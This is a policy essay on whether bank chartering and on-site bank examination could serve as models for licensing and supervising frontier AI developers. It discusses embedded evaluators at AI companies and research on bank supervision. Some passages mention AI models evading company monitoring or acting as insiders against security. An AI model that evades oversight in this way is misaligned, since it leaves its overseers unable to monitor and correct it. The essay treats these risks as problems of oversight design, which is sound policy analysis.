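Community banks complain that the new trust banks escape the rules that apply to insured banks and their parent companies. ICBA sued on 2 October 2026, arguing that the OCC lacked the authority to charter them (Williams, 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The case threatens 21 charters, according to Sanneh (2026, *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*). The plaintiffs have a better chance than they would have a few years ago, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Meanwhile, the new banks are getting started, and Coinbase's charter had taken effect by early November (Smith, 2026, *Coinbase National Trust Bank Charter Takes Effect Under OCC*).

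An AI licence would be prone to the same kind of dispute. If Congress required a licence for "frontier AI development and related activities", the agency would have to decide whether this covered a company that only modifies other developers' models. A court could overrule the agency years later, after companies had built their businesses around its decision. Congress can reduce this risk by defining the activity in the law, but a precise definition of a fast-changing technology will soon be out of date.

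Discretion over entry also raises suspicions of favouritism. In August 2026 the OCC gave conditional approval to World Liberty Financial, a crypto venture co-founded by members of President Trump's family (Lucy, 2026, *Trump-linked crypto firm gets OCC nod for trust bank charter*). The agency may have treated it like any other applicant, but the president nominates the Comptroller, and the approval letters contain too little explanation to reassure a sceptic. Stewart reports that many applicants are hurrying to finish before Trump's term ends because some companies with conditional approval never got final approval after Joe Biden took office. AI developers could expect similar swings between administrations.

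### What an AI developer would file

An AI company can already apply to the OCC for a bank charter. Catena Labs, an AI start-up, sought a trust charter in May 2026 to offer custody and investment services, according to National Mortgage News' *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026). A licence to train frontier models would need a different application, though parts of the bank form would need little change.

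| Bank application | AI counterpart | Is there an accepted standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of managers and owners | Careers, finances and past misconduct | Largely |
| Board and compliance staff | Who can stop a training run or a release | In part |
| Capital and backers | Sources of money and computing power | Largely, for the accounts |
| Security controls | Protection of models and research secrets | In part |
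| Business plan | Planned models, expected abilities, tests and limits on use | No, for untested abilities |
| Deposit insurance | None | No |

Background checks would work much as they do in banking. An agency can find out whether a chief executive has lied to investors or ignored earlier regulators. Relevant experience is harder to assess. Thousands of people have fiduciary experience, so the OCC could fault Wise's managers for lacking it. But very few people have run a frontier laboratory, and nearly all of them work for the companies that would be applying.

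The governance review would also transfer fairly well. An applicant could show that its board has the power to delay a product, that its safety staff report to someone outside the product team, and that employees can raise concerns without losing their jobs. Officials could check all this from documents and interviews, though the board may never use its power.

A national bank must deal with its organisers and other insiders on terms no better than it would offer anyone else. Several AI developers buy computing power from companies that also own shares in them, so a similar funding rule would require officials to examine those contracts. Officials would also want to know what would happen if a developer ran out of money halfway through a training run, and whether it would cut its safety work first.

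An agency could test a developer's security only in part. Auditors already test companies against general cybersecurity standards, and the agency could set stricter ones for developers whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) a foreign government might want to steal. It would be much harder to show that a developer's defences would stop a determined state or a capable AI system working inside the company.

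The business plan is the hardest requirement to apply to AI developers. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that can carry out AI research by itself, and predicts that the model will not be able to evade the company's monitoring. An official can check a bank's loan forecast against how similar loans performed, but there may be no similar model to check this prediction against, and the developer has not yet built its own. The developer also could not define its products specifically, because customers will find uses for a general-purpose model that nobody listed in advance.

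Officials could still judge how the applicant plans to handle what it does not know. They could ask which test results would make it stop, who would run the tests, and whether the company had kept similar promises before. The answers would be better evidence of how careful the developer is than of how dangerous the model is, since a careful company can still build something dangerous if the tests miss it.

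The OCC's division between preliminary and final approval offers a partial remedy. An agency could approve a developer's managers, funding and security before training began, and then examine the finished model. That examination would have to come before internal use as well as public release, since a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The security review could not wait until then, because the model would already exist and someone could steal it.

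Slow approval would be a serious problem. A developer that waited as long as a new bank does would probably have replaced its leading model before the agency finished its review. A small bank's plan may also describe its business reasonably well for several years, whereas each new AI model could differ significantly from the last. The agency would have to approve each model separately, or license the company and keep monitoring what it builds.

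### Which companies would need a licence

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is the most familiar trigger for AI rules. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run. But a fixed threshold can become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the law requires a licence above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a company could match a model trained at the threshold using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth as many, without needing a licence. The agency could lower the threshold, but it would then have to license many more companies, including some whose models were no longer near the frontier.

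Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, identifying them by a measure such as total annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, partly because developers now get better results by letting models work longer on each answer. A high spending threshold would also exempt most start-ups and university researchers.

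Their more important argument is that a developer can cause harm through poor security or careless internal use of an unreleased model, and a rule that applies only when it releases a particular model will miss both. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument because it happened during internal training and tests. Bank supervision is similarly broad. Taking deposits brings a company under supervision, but examiners then look at the whole bank.

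However, spending is an imperfect measure of danger. A small company might cheaply imitate a frontier model or find a much more efficient way to train one. A large retailer might spend heavily on AI for its warehouses without building anything near the frontier. Companies could also divide their spending among affiliates, so the law would need a test of common control like the one in banking. Supervising the original developer also does little to reduce the danger from a model whose weights anyone can download and modify.

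A threshold based on company valuation would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, but it has worse problems. A private company may be valued only when it raises money, and a technology conglomerate's value may depend mostly on advertising or phones. A falling share price could also release a developer from supervision just when it was short of money and tempted to cut corners.

A spending threshold seems the best of these options, provided the agency can also require a licence from a company that spends less but whose models match the frontier in tests. American financial law has a precedent in the power a council of regulators has had since 2010 to place large financial companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. But in 2016 the insurer MetLife persuaded a court to overturn the council's decision to include it, so an AI agency would need to give good reasons for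 each company it added.

### Existing developers and new ones

Most bank applicants have not yet opened, so the OCC can refuse them without closing an operating bank. A new AI licence would apply first to companies that already have millions of customers. If Congress exempted them, the most capable developers would avoid a test that their smaller rivals had to pass. Temporary licences with a deadline for full approval would make more sense.

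Existing developers would be easier to assess in one respect, because they have a record. The OCC used Wise's record against it. An equally strict AI agency would have to decide how much the security incidents of 2026 should count against OpenAI and Anthropic. Refusing a licence would be much harder for the agency than refusing Wise was for the OCC, because Wise could carry on its payments business without a trust charter, while a refused AI developer would have to stop training frontier models. Companies would know this and might not take the threat of refusal seriously, so the agency would need milder options, such as limiting the size of the next model until the company fixed a particular fault.

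Zaring describes two schools of thought on whether licensing keeps out dangerous companies or just competitors. One holds that governments license dangerous activities because those who profit from them do not bear the full cost of an accident. Making companies pay afterwards may not be enough. The operator of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, for example, had insurance for at most $1.1 billion, against an expected cost of around $200 billion. The other school holds that licences mainly protect the companies that already have them. Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of this view, wanted to abolish licences even for doctors.

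The trust-charter dispute partly supports both. Community banks may be right that uninsured crypto banks are risky, but they are also asking a court to remove potential competitors. Large AI developers would have a similar incentive to argue for strict entry tests, and they could better afford the lawyers and security staff needed to pass them. An AI agency would make this worse if it copied some features of bank chartering. A fast route for established groups would help Google more than a start-up, and asking for stronger applications in competitive markets would protect the companies already in them.

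A high spending threshold would let new developers grow before they had to apply. But a start-up approaching the threshold would face a sudden increase in costs, and might prefer to sell itself to a licensed rival. The agency could soften this by phasing in requirements as developers grow, starting with basic security and incident reporting and leaving a full review of governance and testing until they near the frontier. It could also publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that start-ups could learn what had satisfied officials without hiring former agency staff.

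## How examiners supervise banks from the inside, and the evaluators now inside AI companies

When founders apply for a charter, the OCC has to judge the proposed bank mostly from its plans. Once the bank opens, examiners can inspect its books and question its staff for as long as it stays in business. In the autumn of 2026, some AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both groups see much that the public does not, but a bank must admit examiners by law, while an AI company admits evaluators under an agreement it helped to write.

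### A year at a large bank

Every US bank files its accounts with its supervisors each quarter. The largest banks also send daily, weekly and monthly figures, such as their cash and trading losses. Examiners spend much of their time reading these reports, and they call or meet with the bank when a figure looks odd.

Supervisors must also carry out a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks in good condition. A September 2026 rule made nearly 200 more banks eligible for the longer interval, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. At the largest banks, examination is continuous. The OCC keeps resident examiners in these banks' offices, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so working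 inside the bank probably matters less than knowing it well.

Each year the team chooses parts of the bank to look at closely. Suppose it picks the payments system. Examiners ask for past audits, records of outages and a list of the software the system runs on. They interview the engineers, then check a sample of machines to see whether the bank installed security updates when it said it did. They find that some payments run on an operating system whose maker no longer fixes its flaws.

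The examiners discuss this with the managers and then put it in writing as a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which the bank must correct. The board sees the MRA, and managers propose a remedy and a deadline. Once the bank has replaced the system, its internal auditors test the replacement and the examiners decide whether to close the MRA. If the bank does nothing, the agency can issue a formal order.

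Examiners also give the bank a CAMELS rating. They score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time) and sensitivity to market risk from 1, the best, to 5. They also choose an overall score on the same scale, which need not be the average of the six. A bank with plenty of capital and good profits can get a 3 overall if examiners distrust its managers. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from buying other banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes ratings as an overall judgement based on examinations, open findings and whatever supervisors learn between examinations.

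### Access, pay and secrecy

Examiners do not need the bank's permission to see a document. Congress gave the agencies visitorial powers, an old legal term for the right to inspect a corporation's affairs, and the Supreme Court has tended to read these powers broadly. A bank that shows an examiner its lawyers' confidential advice can still withhold that advice from everyone else, which removes a strong reason to refuse.

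Banks pay for most of this through fees, but there are safeguards against conflicts of interest. The OCC sets the fees for all its banks, and a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot withhold payment or hire a different one. It can switch to a state charter, though that is a large step. Examiners draw their salaries from the agency and face limits on owning bank shares and borrowing from the banks they examine. A senior examiner must generally wait a year before taking a job at a recently supervised bank, and the agencies periodically rotate the leaders of large-bank teams.

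Examination findings and ratings are confidential, mainly because news of a bad rating could start a run. Managers may also speak more freely if they expect their answers to stay private. But confidentiality also means outsiders cannot easily judge how well examiners do their job. In 2026 the FDIC and OCC proposed letting banks disclose some of this information without asking first. The OCC's definition of confidential supervisory information would still cover examination reports, letters between the bank and its supervisors, and internal agency memos (Morrison Foerster, *Monthly Deposits*, 2026).

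### Objecting when no rule is broken

There may be no regulation that mentions the operating system in the example above. Examiners can still object to it, because Congress allows the agencies to act against any "unsafe or unsound practice". Congress did not define the phrase, and courts have often relied on a description that John Horne, then the chief regulator of savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could expose the bank, its shareholders or the insurance fund to abnormal risk or loss.

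This breadth lets examiners respond to new products, but it also makes supervision hard to predict. Bankers cannot look up what counts as prudent, and because findings are secret, they cannot see what examiners demanded of other banks. Examiners sometimes review several banks together, called a horizontal review, and bankers complain that the best practice examiners find at one bank can become an expectation for all.

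In comments on a 2025 proposal to define the standard, critics of the old system argued that matters requiring attention (MRAs) had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private conversations with individual banks. They also said a high share of findings had little to do with financial danger. The complaint that supervision is unpredictable is fair, but it is hard to fix without also removing the discretion that lets examiners object to something new.

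### The narrowing of 2025 and 2026

All three federal agencies have recently told examiners to concentrate on material financial risk, meaning threats large enough to matter to a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve issued new operating principles to its staff in October 2025. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) revised them in April, and the Federal Reserve posted another statement with the same title (Federal Reserve, 2026) on 24 September. Because these are instructions to staff, the Federal Reserve can change them without public rulemaking.

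The OCC and FDIC published their changes as a joint rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September. It took effect on 2 November and covers 3,686 institutions. A future administration that disagreed with it would have to write a new rule. The table compares the joint rule with the Federal Reserve's April principles.

| Supervisor's step | OCC and FDIC rule | Federal Reserve, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
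| Observation, which the bank may ignore | A weakness that does not meet the MRA standard | A shortcoming that does not meet the MRA standard |
| MRA, which the bank must act on | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm | A deficiency with a significant probability of causing significant financial harm |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe practice | An imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm | A practice with an abnormal probability of causing abnormal financial harm |

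Supervisors can also act on harm that has already happened. The OCC and FDIC can act on a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund too, and can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) when a bank breaks a banking law. At the Federal Reserve, a large and sudden outflow of cash would clearly count as significant harm. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judges in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the April principles favour the banks on balance.

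The old operating system might still lead to a matter requiring attention (MRA). The OCC and FDIC give unsupported software as an example of a weakness that attackers commonly exploit and that other controls may not make up for. If the examiners had found only that the bank had no written procedure for approving new software, that would probably now be an observation. As OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains, the bank does not have to show an observation to its board. Examiners may not keep track of whether the bank responded, and cannot turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it for years.

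Under the Federal Reserve's April principles, examiners should also now rely on a bank's own auditors to confirm a repair, unless those auditors are ineffective or have not checked it. Examiners should close the finding once the bank has fixed the fault, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts, and open a new one if it doesn't. They should no longer conduct horizontal reviews at the largest banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. If a bank discovers its own fault and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally record only an observation. This rewards banks for looking for their own faults, but it may mean that fewer serious faults reach the board as formal findings.

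According to a 2026 OCC bulletin, the agency now generally gives a bank a chance to fix a problem before taking enforcement action. The OCC has also published its manual on matters requiring attention (MRAs) for the first time, which should help with the complaint about predictability.

CAMELS ratings may change next. In May 2026 a council of the banking agencies proposed tying them more closely to financial condition, and *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) described a major change in supervision. The proposal was still pending when the OCC and FDIC finished their rule. The Federal Reserve has already told staff to give the management component no more weight than the others. In November 2025 its board also voted 5–1 to change the test for whether a large bank counts as "well managed", and American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed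 review system* reports the result. Because the test changed, the better ratings give outsiders little evidence of whether the banks themselves improved.

### Is the narrower standard better?

The agencies argue that paperwork takes examiners' and bankers' time away from problems that could cause a bank to fail. The OCC expects the reduction in MRAs to save banks more than $100 million a year. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, said the agency was "sharpening" its focus, according to Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board Releases Information Regarding Enhancements To Bank Supervision* (2025). Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, has denied that the joint rule weakens oversight. The American Action Forum, a think tank, sees the rule as a way to reduce overreach by examiners, but doubts that it will achieve much unless the agencies' culture changes.

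Opponents told the agencies that waiting until harm is likely often means waiting too long. They also worried about improbable but enormous dangers. For example, a bank with $10 billion of capital might have two weaknesses. One has a 60% chance of costing $1 billion, an average loss of $600 million. The other has a 5% chance of costing $20 billion, an average loss of $1 billion, and would destroy the bank. A standard that requires harm to be "likely" would cover the first weakness more easily than the second, even though the second is the greater danger.

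The agencies have a partial answer. They refused to attach a percentage to "likely", and an examiner could argue that the second weakness creates a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The standard for an MRA is also lower. The agencies say this lower standard would have let examiners act before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, because a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable during 2022. That is plausible in theory, but an examiner who wants to warn about a 5% chance now has a harder case to make, and the bank has more grounds for appeal.

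Some commenters also said that bad procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that nobody had demonstrated the link and that it did not match their experience, but they published no data showing the opposite. The OCC accepts that the rule could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a failure, but thinks this unlikely. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says that in practice the rule leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk.

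The critics now also cite the risks of AI. A letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June criticized the government for slashing the number of bank examiners just as AI was making cyberattacks easier. In October the committee's top Democrat asked the agencies to scrap the new limits for similar reasons, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The joint rule covers cyber weaknesses, but examiners must first connect them to material financial harm, which is difficult when the threat changes every few months.

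One commenter objected that a large bank might cause or spread a problem without suffering much itself. The agencies replied that risk to the wider system was outside the scope of the rule. This is the most important objection for anyone hoping to apply bank supervision to AI, because the main concern with an AI developer would be that it could endanger other people while staying profitable.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

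In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked frontier developers to host outside evaluators long term, give them roughly the access that internal risk teams have, and let them publish their findings with limited redactions. He also wanted the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two, if companies used it to make AI safer, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

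Under terms published on 15 October, Anthropic gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

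| | Examiners at a large bank | METR staff at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The government | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement |
| What they can see | Whatever the agency demands | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever falls within the agreed scope |
| Who reads the findings | The bank and the agencies | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions |
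| Company's control over the report | None, but it can appeal | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | None | None |

The access at Anthropic is a real advance. Earlier in 2026, METR worked mainly from documents when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Somebody working inside the company can find out things that nobody thought to put in a document. Even so, Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show how much a narrow right to redact can remove.

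An evaluator can become reluctant to upset an AI company even when the company pays it nothing, because the evaluator needs access to do its work. Money may be less of a problem than critics of auditing usually assume. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could afford to turn down a developer that offered bad terms, but it would then lose its access to that developer.

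### Julie Andersen Hill's objection

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, rejected the banking comparison in an interview with CNBC. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of the CNBC story, gives her argument. Bank supervisors can make a bank stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, and in extreme cases can close it, while the evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report. Hill thinks that if the company also picks the evaluators, decides what they see and can ignore them, they resemble an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

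Hill also pointed out that bank examiners have standards to apply. Frontier AI has no body of law that defines what is forbidden or what follows from a serious finding. She acknowledged that bank examiners have missed major failures, and that they can grow too close to the banks and impose costs that small firms struggle to bear. But she argued that if AI really could destroy society, somebody independent must be able to shut it down.

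Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related complaint about independence. METR has hired people from the frontier laboratories, has worked mainly with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has little obligation to rotate. Raji credited METR for publishing details of its contract with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but said the contract also showed how far OpenAI controlled the investigation's scope, METR's access and what METR could publish. She wants a body independent of the companies to decide which evaluators are qualified, what they may inspect and where their findings go.

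The best reply to Hill comes from the history of bank examination. The OCC and FDIC note in their joint rule that examiners wrote MRAs, or something like them, long before Congress gave the agencies full enforcement powers. A 1951 handbook called them one of the most important parts of an examination report, but the agencies gained the power to issue cease-and-desist orders only in 1966. For about a century before that, national bank examiners relied heavily on persuasion, backed by little except drastic threats such as taking away the charter, and most people would still call them examiners.

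Unlike bank examiners, embedded evaluators can also tell the public what they find. A critical report could put off customers or give legislators a reason to act. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can find risks that the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. He did not think early access had compromised his team's independence, since the developers wanted to know what was wrong.

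This reply shows that evaluators can be useful without the power to give orders. The comparison with banking still fails, because even the examiners of 1951 had a legal right to enter the bank, and the bank knew that the government could close it. METR has neither advantage at Anthropic. Publication is also slow, and it works badly when the company may remove the evidence or when the danger comes from a model already running inside the company. Raji's test is whether an unfavourable finding has consequences, and by that test the present arrangements are a promising experiment in access. Anthropic's own head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has said that companies cannot check their own homework.

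### What a public examiner would need

A public examiner of AI companies would first need a right of access that no company could withdraw. That access would have to cover unreleased models, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Ziegler explained that outside tests can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous. To judge the whole system, an evaluator may also need its instructions, tools and permissions, the controls around it, and logs of what it tried to do. Examiners would also want to see how staff use the models and which warnings they override.

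Because the agency would then hold every developer's secrets, its staff would need security clearances, which can take months and would exclude some of the many AI researchers who are not US citizens. It should probably leave the most sensitive material with the developers. Bank regulators have moved in this direction. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that they will use on-site reviews more and tell banks about breaches of their data within 72 hours. METR's experience suggests such precautions are necessary. In 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

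Civil-service pay limits would be a bigger obstacle to hiring examiners than the total cost. If the agency assigned 20 examiners to each of six developers and spent $1 million a year on each examiner, the total would be $120 million, which the developers could easily cover through fees. But Congress would have to exempt the agency from normal civil-service pay, as it has done on a more modest scale for the bank regulators. Qualified examiners may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees US company auditors, told CNBC that very few people can currently check an AI system and its outputs, as opposed to the process its developer followed.

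Rotating examiners between companies would help keep them from adopting the views of the company they supervise. Rotation is easier in banking, where the OCC oversees hundreds of institutions. With six developers, an examiner who moves will often go to a direct rival, carrying knowledge of unreleased models and research methods. The agency could instead rotate examiners through a central testing team, and make them wait a year or more before taking a job at any developer. That wait would deter some good applicants, which is another reason to pay examiners well.

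The same examiners should be able to compare developers. The Federal Reserve may have good reasons to cut back horizontal reviews of banks, which have had a century and a half to work out what prudent banking looks like. AI developers have had far less time, and an examiner could see that one company monitors its internal agents and another does not, a difference neither company could easily discover alone.

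Finally, examiners would need a legal standard to apply. Congress could let them object to any practice that might reasonably be expected to cause serious harm to people outside the company, even if no specific rule forbids it. It should not simply borrow banking's generally accepted standards of prudent operation, because if every developer is rushing, rushing is the accepted standard. The bank agencies have kept the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, and an AI examiner would need that power from the start. Deadlines for fixing a fault would also have to suit how quickly developers replace their models.

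## Whether bank supervision reduces risk

Public examiners inside AI companies would be expensive and intrusive, so it matters whether examiners make banks safer. The evidence suggests they do, mostly by restraining risky lending and making weak banks admit their losses. But examiners can recognise a danger but still act too late, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

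Supervisors spend most of their time on banks that are large, complicated or in trouble. Suppose they spend 1,000 hours a year at each of 100 weak banks and 100 hours at each of 900 strong ones, and that ten weak banks and nine strong ones fail. The weak banks fail at ten times the rate of the strong ones (10% against 1%), even if the extra supervision halved their failures from 20 to ten. Researchers at the New York Fed warned that someone reading such figures naively would conclude that supervision creates risky banks.

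To avoid this mistake, economists look for banks that got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their health.

### Savings institutions that lost their supervisors

In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock moved to Dallas, which had better flights. The bank supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and mostly made home loans, in five states from Mississippi to New Mexico. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they had to cover almost 500 S&Ls between them, whereas later in the decade a field supervisor normally covered three at most.

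*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares federally chartered S&Ls in these five states with those in the rest of the country from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. All of them had to follow the same federal rules, so only the supervision differed. The paper compares changes over time, so if risky lending had grown by 6% of assets in the five states and by 2% elsewhere, it would attribute the extra 4% to the loss of supervisors.

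The move increased the unsupervised S&Ls' risky property investments by an average of about 3.5% of assets, and by more than 7% by the end of 1985. These S&Ls also grew 15% to 21% faster than the others. They reported slightly higher capital, but only because they made more use of accounting devices such as goodwill. Excluding these, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other S&Ls, when the average S&L reported capital of only about 3.5% of assets.

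Two comparisons suggest that the energy and property boom in Texas does not explain the extra risk-taking. S&Ls in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though neither state produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the five states, which had different supervisors, did not show the same increase in risk-taking. In early 1986 other districts lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing.

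Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The estimate of additional failures is less certain than the effect on lending, because they inferred it from how often S&Ls with similar investments failed elsewhere. They also found that insolvent S&Ls in the five states stayed open longer and cost the fund more when they closed.

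This is strong evidence that ordinary supervision is better than almost none, at least for thinly capitalized firms that had only recently gained the right to make risky loans. It is weak evidence about whether a bank that already has 20 examiners would be safer with 25.

### Similar banks with different amounts of attention

A study of larger and healthier banks comes closer to answering that question. The Federal Reserve supervises banking groups through twelve regional districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In December 2014 the largest group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A group with $20 billion would therefore be among the largest in St Louis but not in New York.

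Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 to check whether a banking group's rank within its district affected how much attention it received. The top five or so in each district got more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. The researchers then compared these groups with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

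The banking groups that got more attention from supervisors had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and steadier earnings. The difference was largest in downturns, when a failure would do the most damage. The researchers estimate that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings, which reduces the risk of default about as much as raising a bank's capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The closely watched groups were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly.

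The design is weaker than the S&L study's. A region's leading bank may be safer because it has loyal customers or little competition, and Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The comparison also excludes the largest groups because no similar group had a lower rank.

The study doesn't identify what the supervisors did with their extra hours. The researchers suggest that the supervisors' presence gave a bank's own risk managers more influence over colleagues who wanted to lend, and that they passed on good practice from other banks.

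### Strict and lenient examiners

Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a timetable set in advance, so researchers can compare how two agencies grade the same bank under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison for state banks with under $10 billion in assets, examined between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising them more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures.

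A CAMELS rating therefore depends partly on who gives it. The timetable also lets researchers test what strictness does in a crisis, because after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, some banks happened to be due a federal examination and others a state one. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) followed about 3,600 of these banks to the end of 2013. They used the timetable to isolate the effect of strictness because federal examiners also hurry to banks already in trouble.

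Stricter supervision made a bank 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect given an average failure rate of 3.4%. Stricter examiners made banks recognize losses on their loans and pay smaller dividends. Banks that failed under them closed more than a year earlier. Failed banks cost the FDIC about 22% of their assets on average, and those under stricter examiners cost about 9 percentage points less than the others. This estimate of the saving is based on only 116 failures and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. At most a third of the saving came from closing banks sooner. The rest probably came from smaller dividends, more accurate accounts, and the closure of some less troubled banks.

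These results seem to contradict the S&L study, where weaker supervision led to more failures, but the timing was different. The S&Ls were still choosing which loans to make, so supervisors could have discouraged the risky ones. By the end of 2008 the banks had already made their bad loans, and a strict examiner could only make them report the losses. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of supervisors' performance, since good supervisors may prevent failures while banks are still choosing their loans but hasten them once the loans have gone bad.

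### How predictable bank failures are

Supervisors can act early only if failing banks look different from healthy ones before they fail. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, with a gap in the 1940s and 1950s. More than 5,000 of these banks failed. Most of those grew quickly, then lost money on their loans and came to depend on expensive borrowing as cheaper deposits made up less of their funding.

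A simple model using these signs predicts failure well. Given one bank that will fail within a year and one that will not, the model assigns the failing bank the higher risk score about 95% of the time in the data since 1959, and 86% of the time in the data before federal deposit insurance. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For failure within five years, the figure since 1959 falls to 83%.

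Even so, most alarms are false because failure is rare. In the modern data, about 34 in 10,000 banks fail in a given year. If a supervisor accepted false alarms at 10% of healthy banks, the model would catch about 31 of the 34 failures but also flag nearly 1,000 banks that survive. Only about 3% of the flagged banks would fail. The model is a good way to decide where to send examiners, but it flags too many healthy banks to be a good basis for closing them.

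Most banks that suffered a run before deposit insurance were probably insolvent already, although a run can in theory destroy a sound bank. Runs on weak but solvent banks account for between 8% and 22% of failures in that period, depending on how much value a closure destroys. Depositors and supervisors were often slow to notice trouble, which is partly why the failures are so easy to predict from the banks' old accounts.

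Shortly before a bank fails, examiners' ratings are more accurate than the bank's accounts. The table, from *Supervising Failing Banks*, shows the ratings in force at US banks between 2000 and 2023.

| CAMELS rating | All banks | Within five years of failure | Within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
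| 5 (worst) | 1% | 24% | 70% |

Ratings could identify about three-quarters of the banks that failed within a year, while falsely flagging fewer than 1% of the others. According to Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, examiners add information that public data lack, especially when they work on site. But part of the ratings' accuracy is circular, because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes. All but 28 of the 557 banks that failed after 2000 did so on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day. A rating of 5 may therefore partly reflect a decision that supervisors are about to make. Over longer periods, simple financial measures predict failure better than ratings do. About half the ratings that failed banks received in their last five years were 1 or 2.

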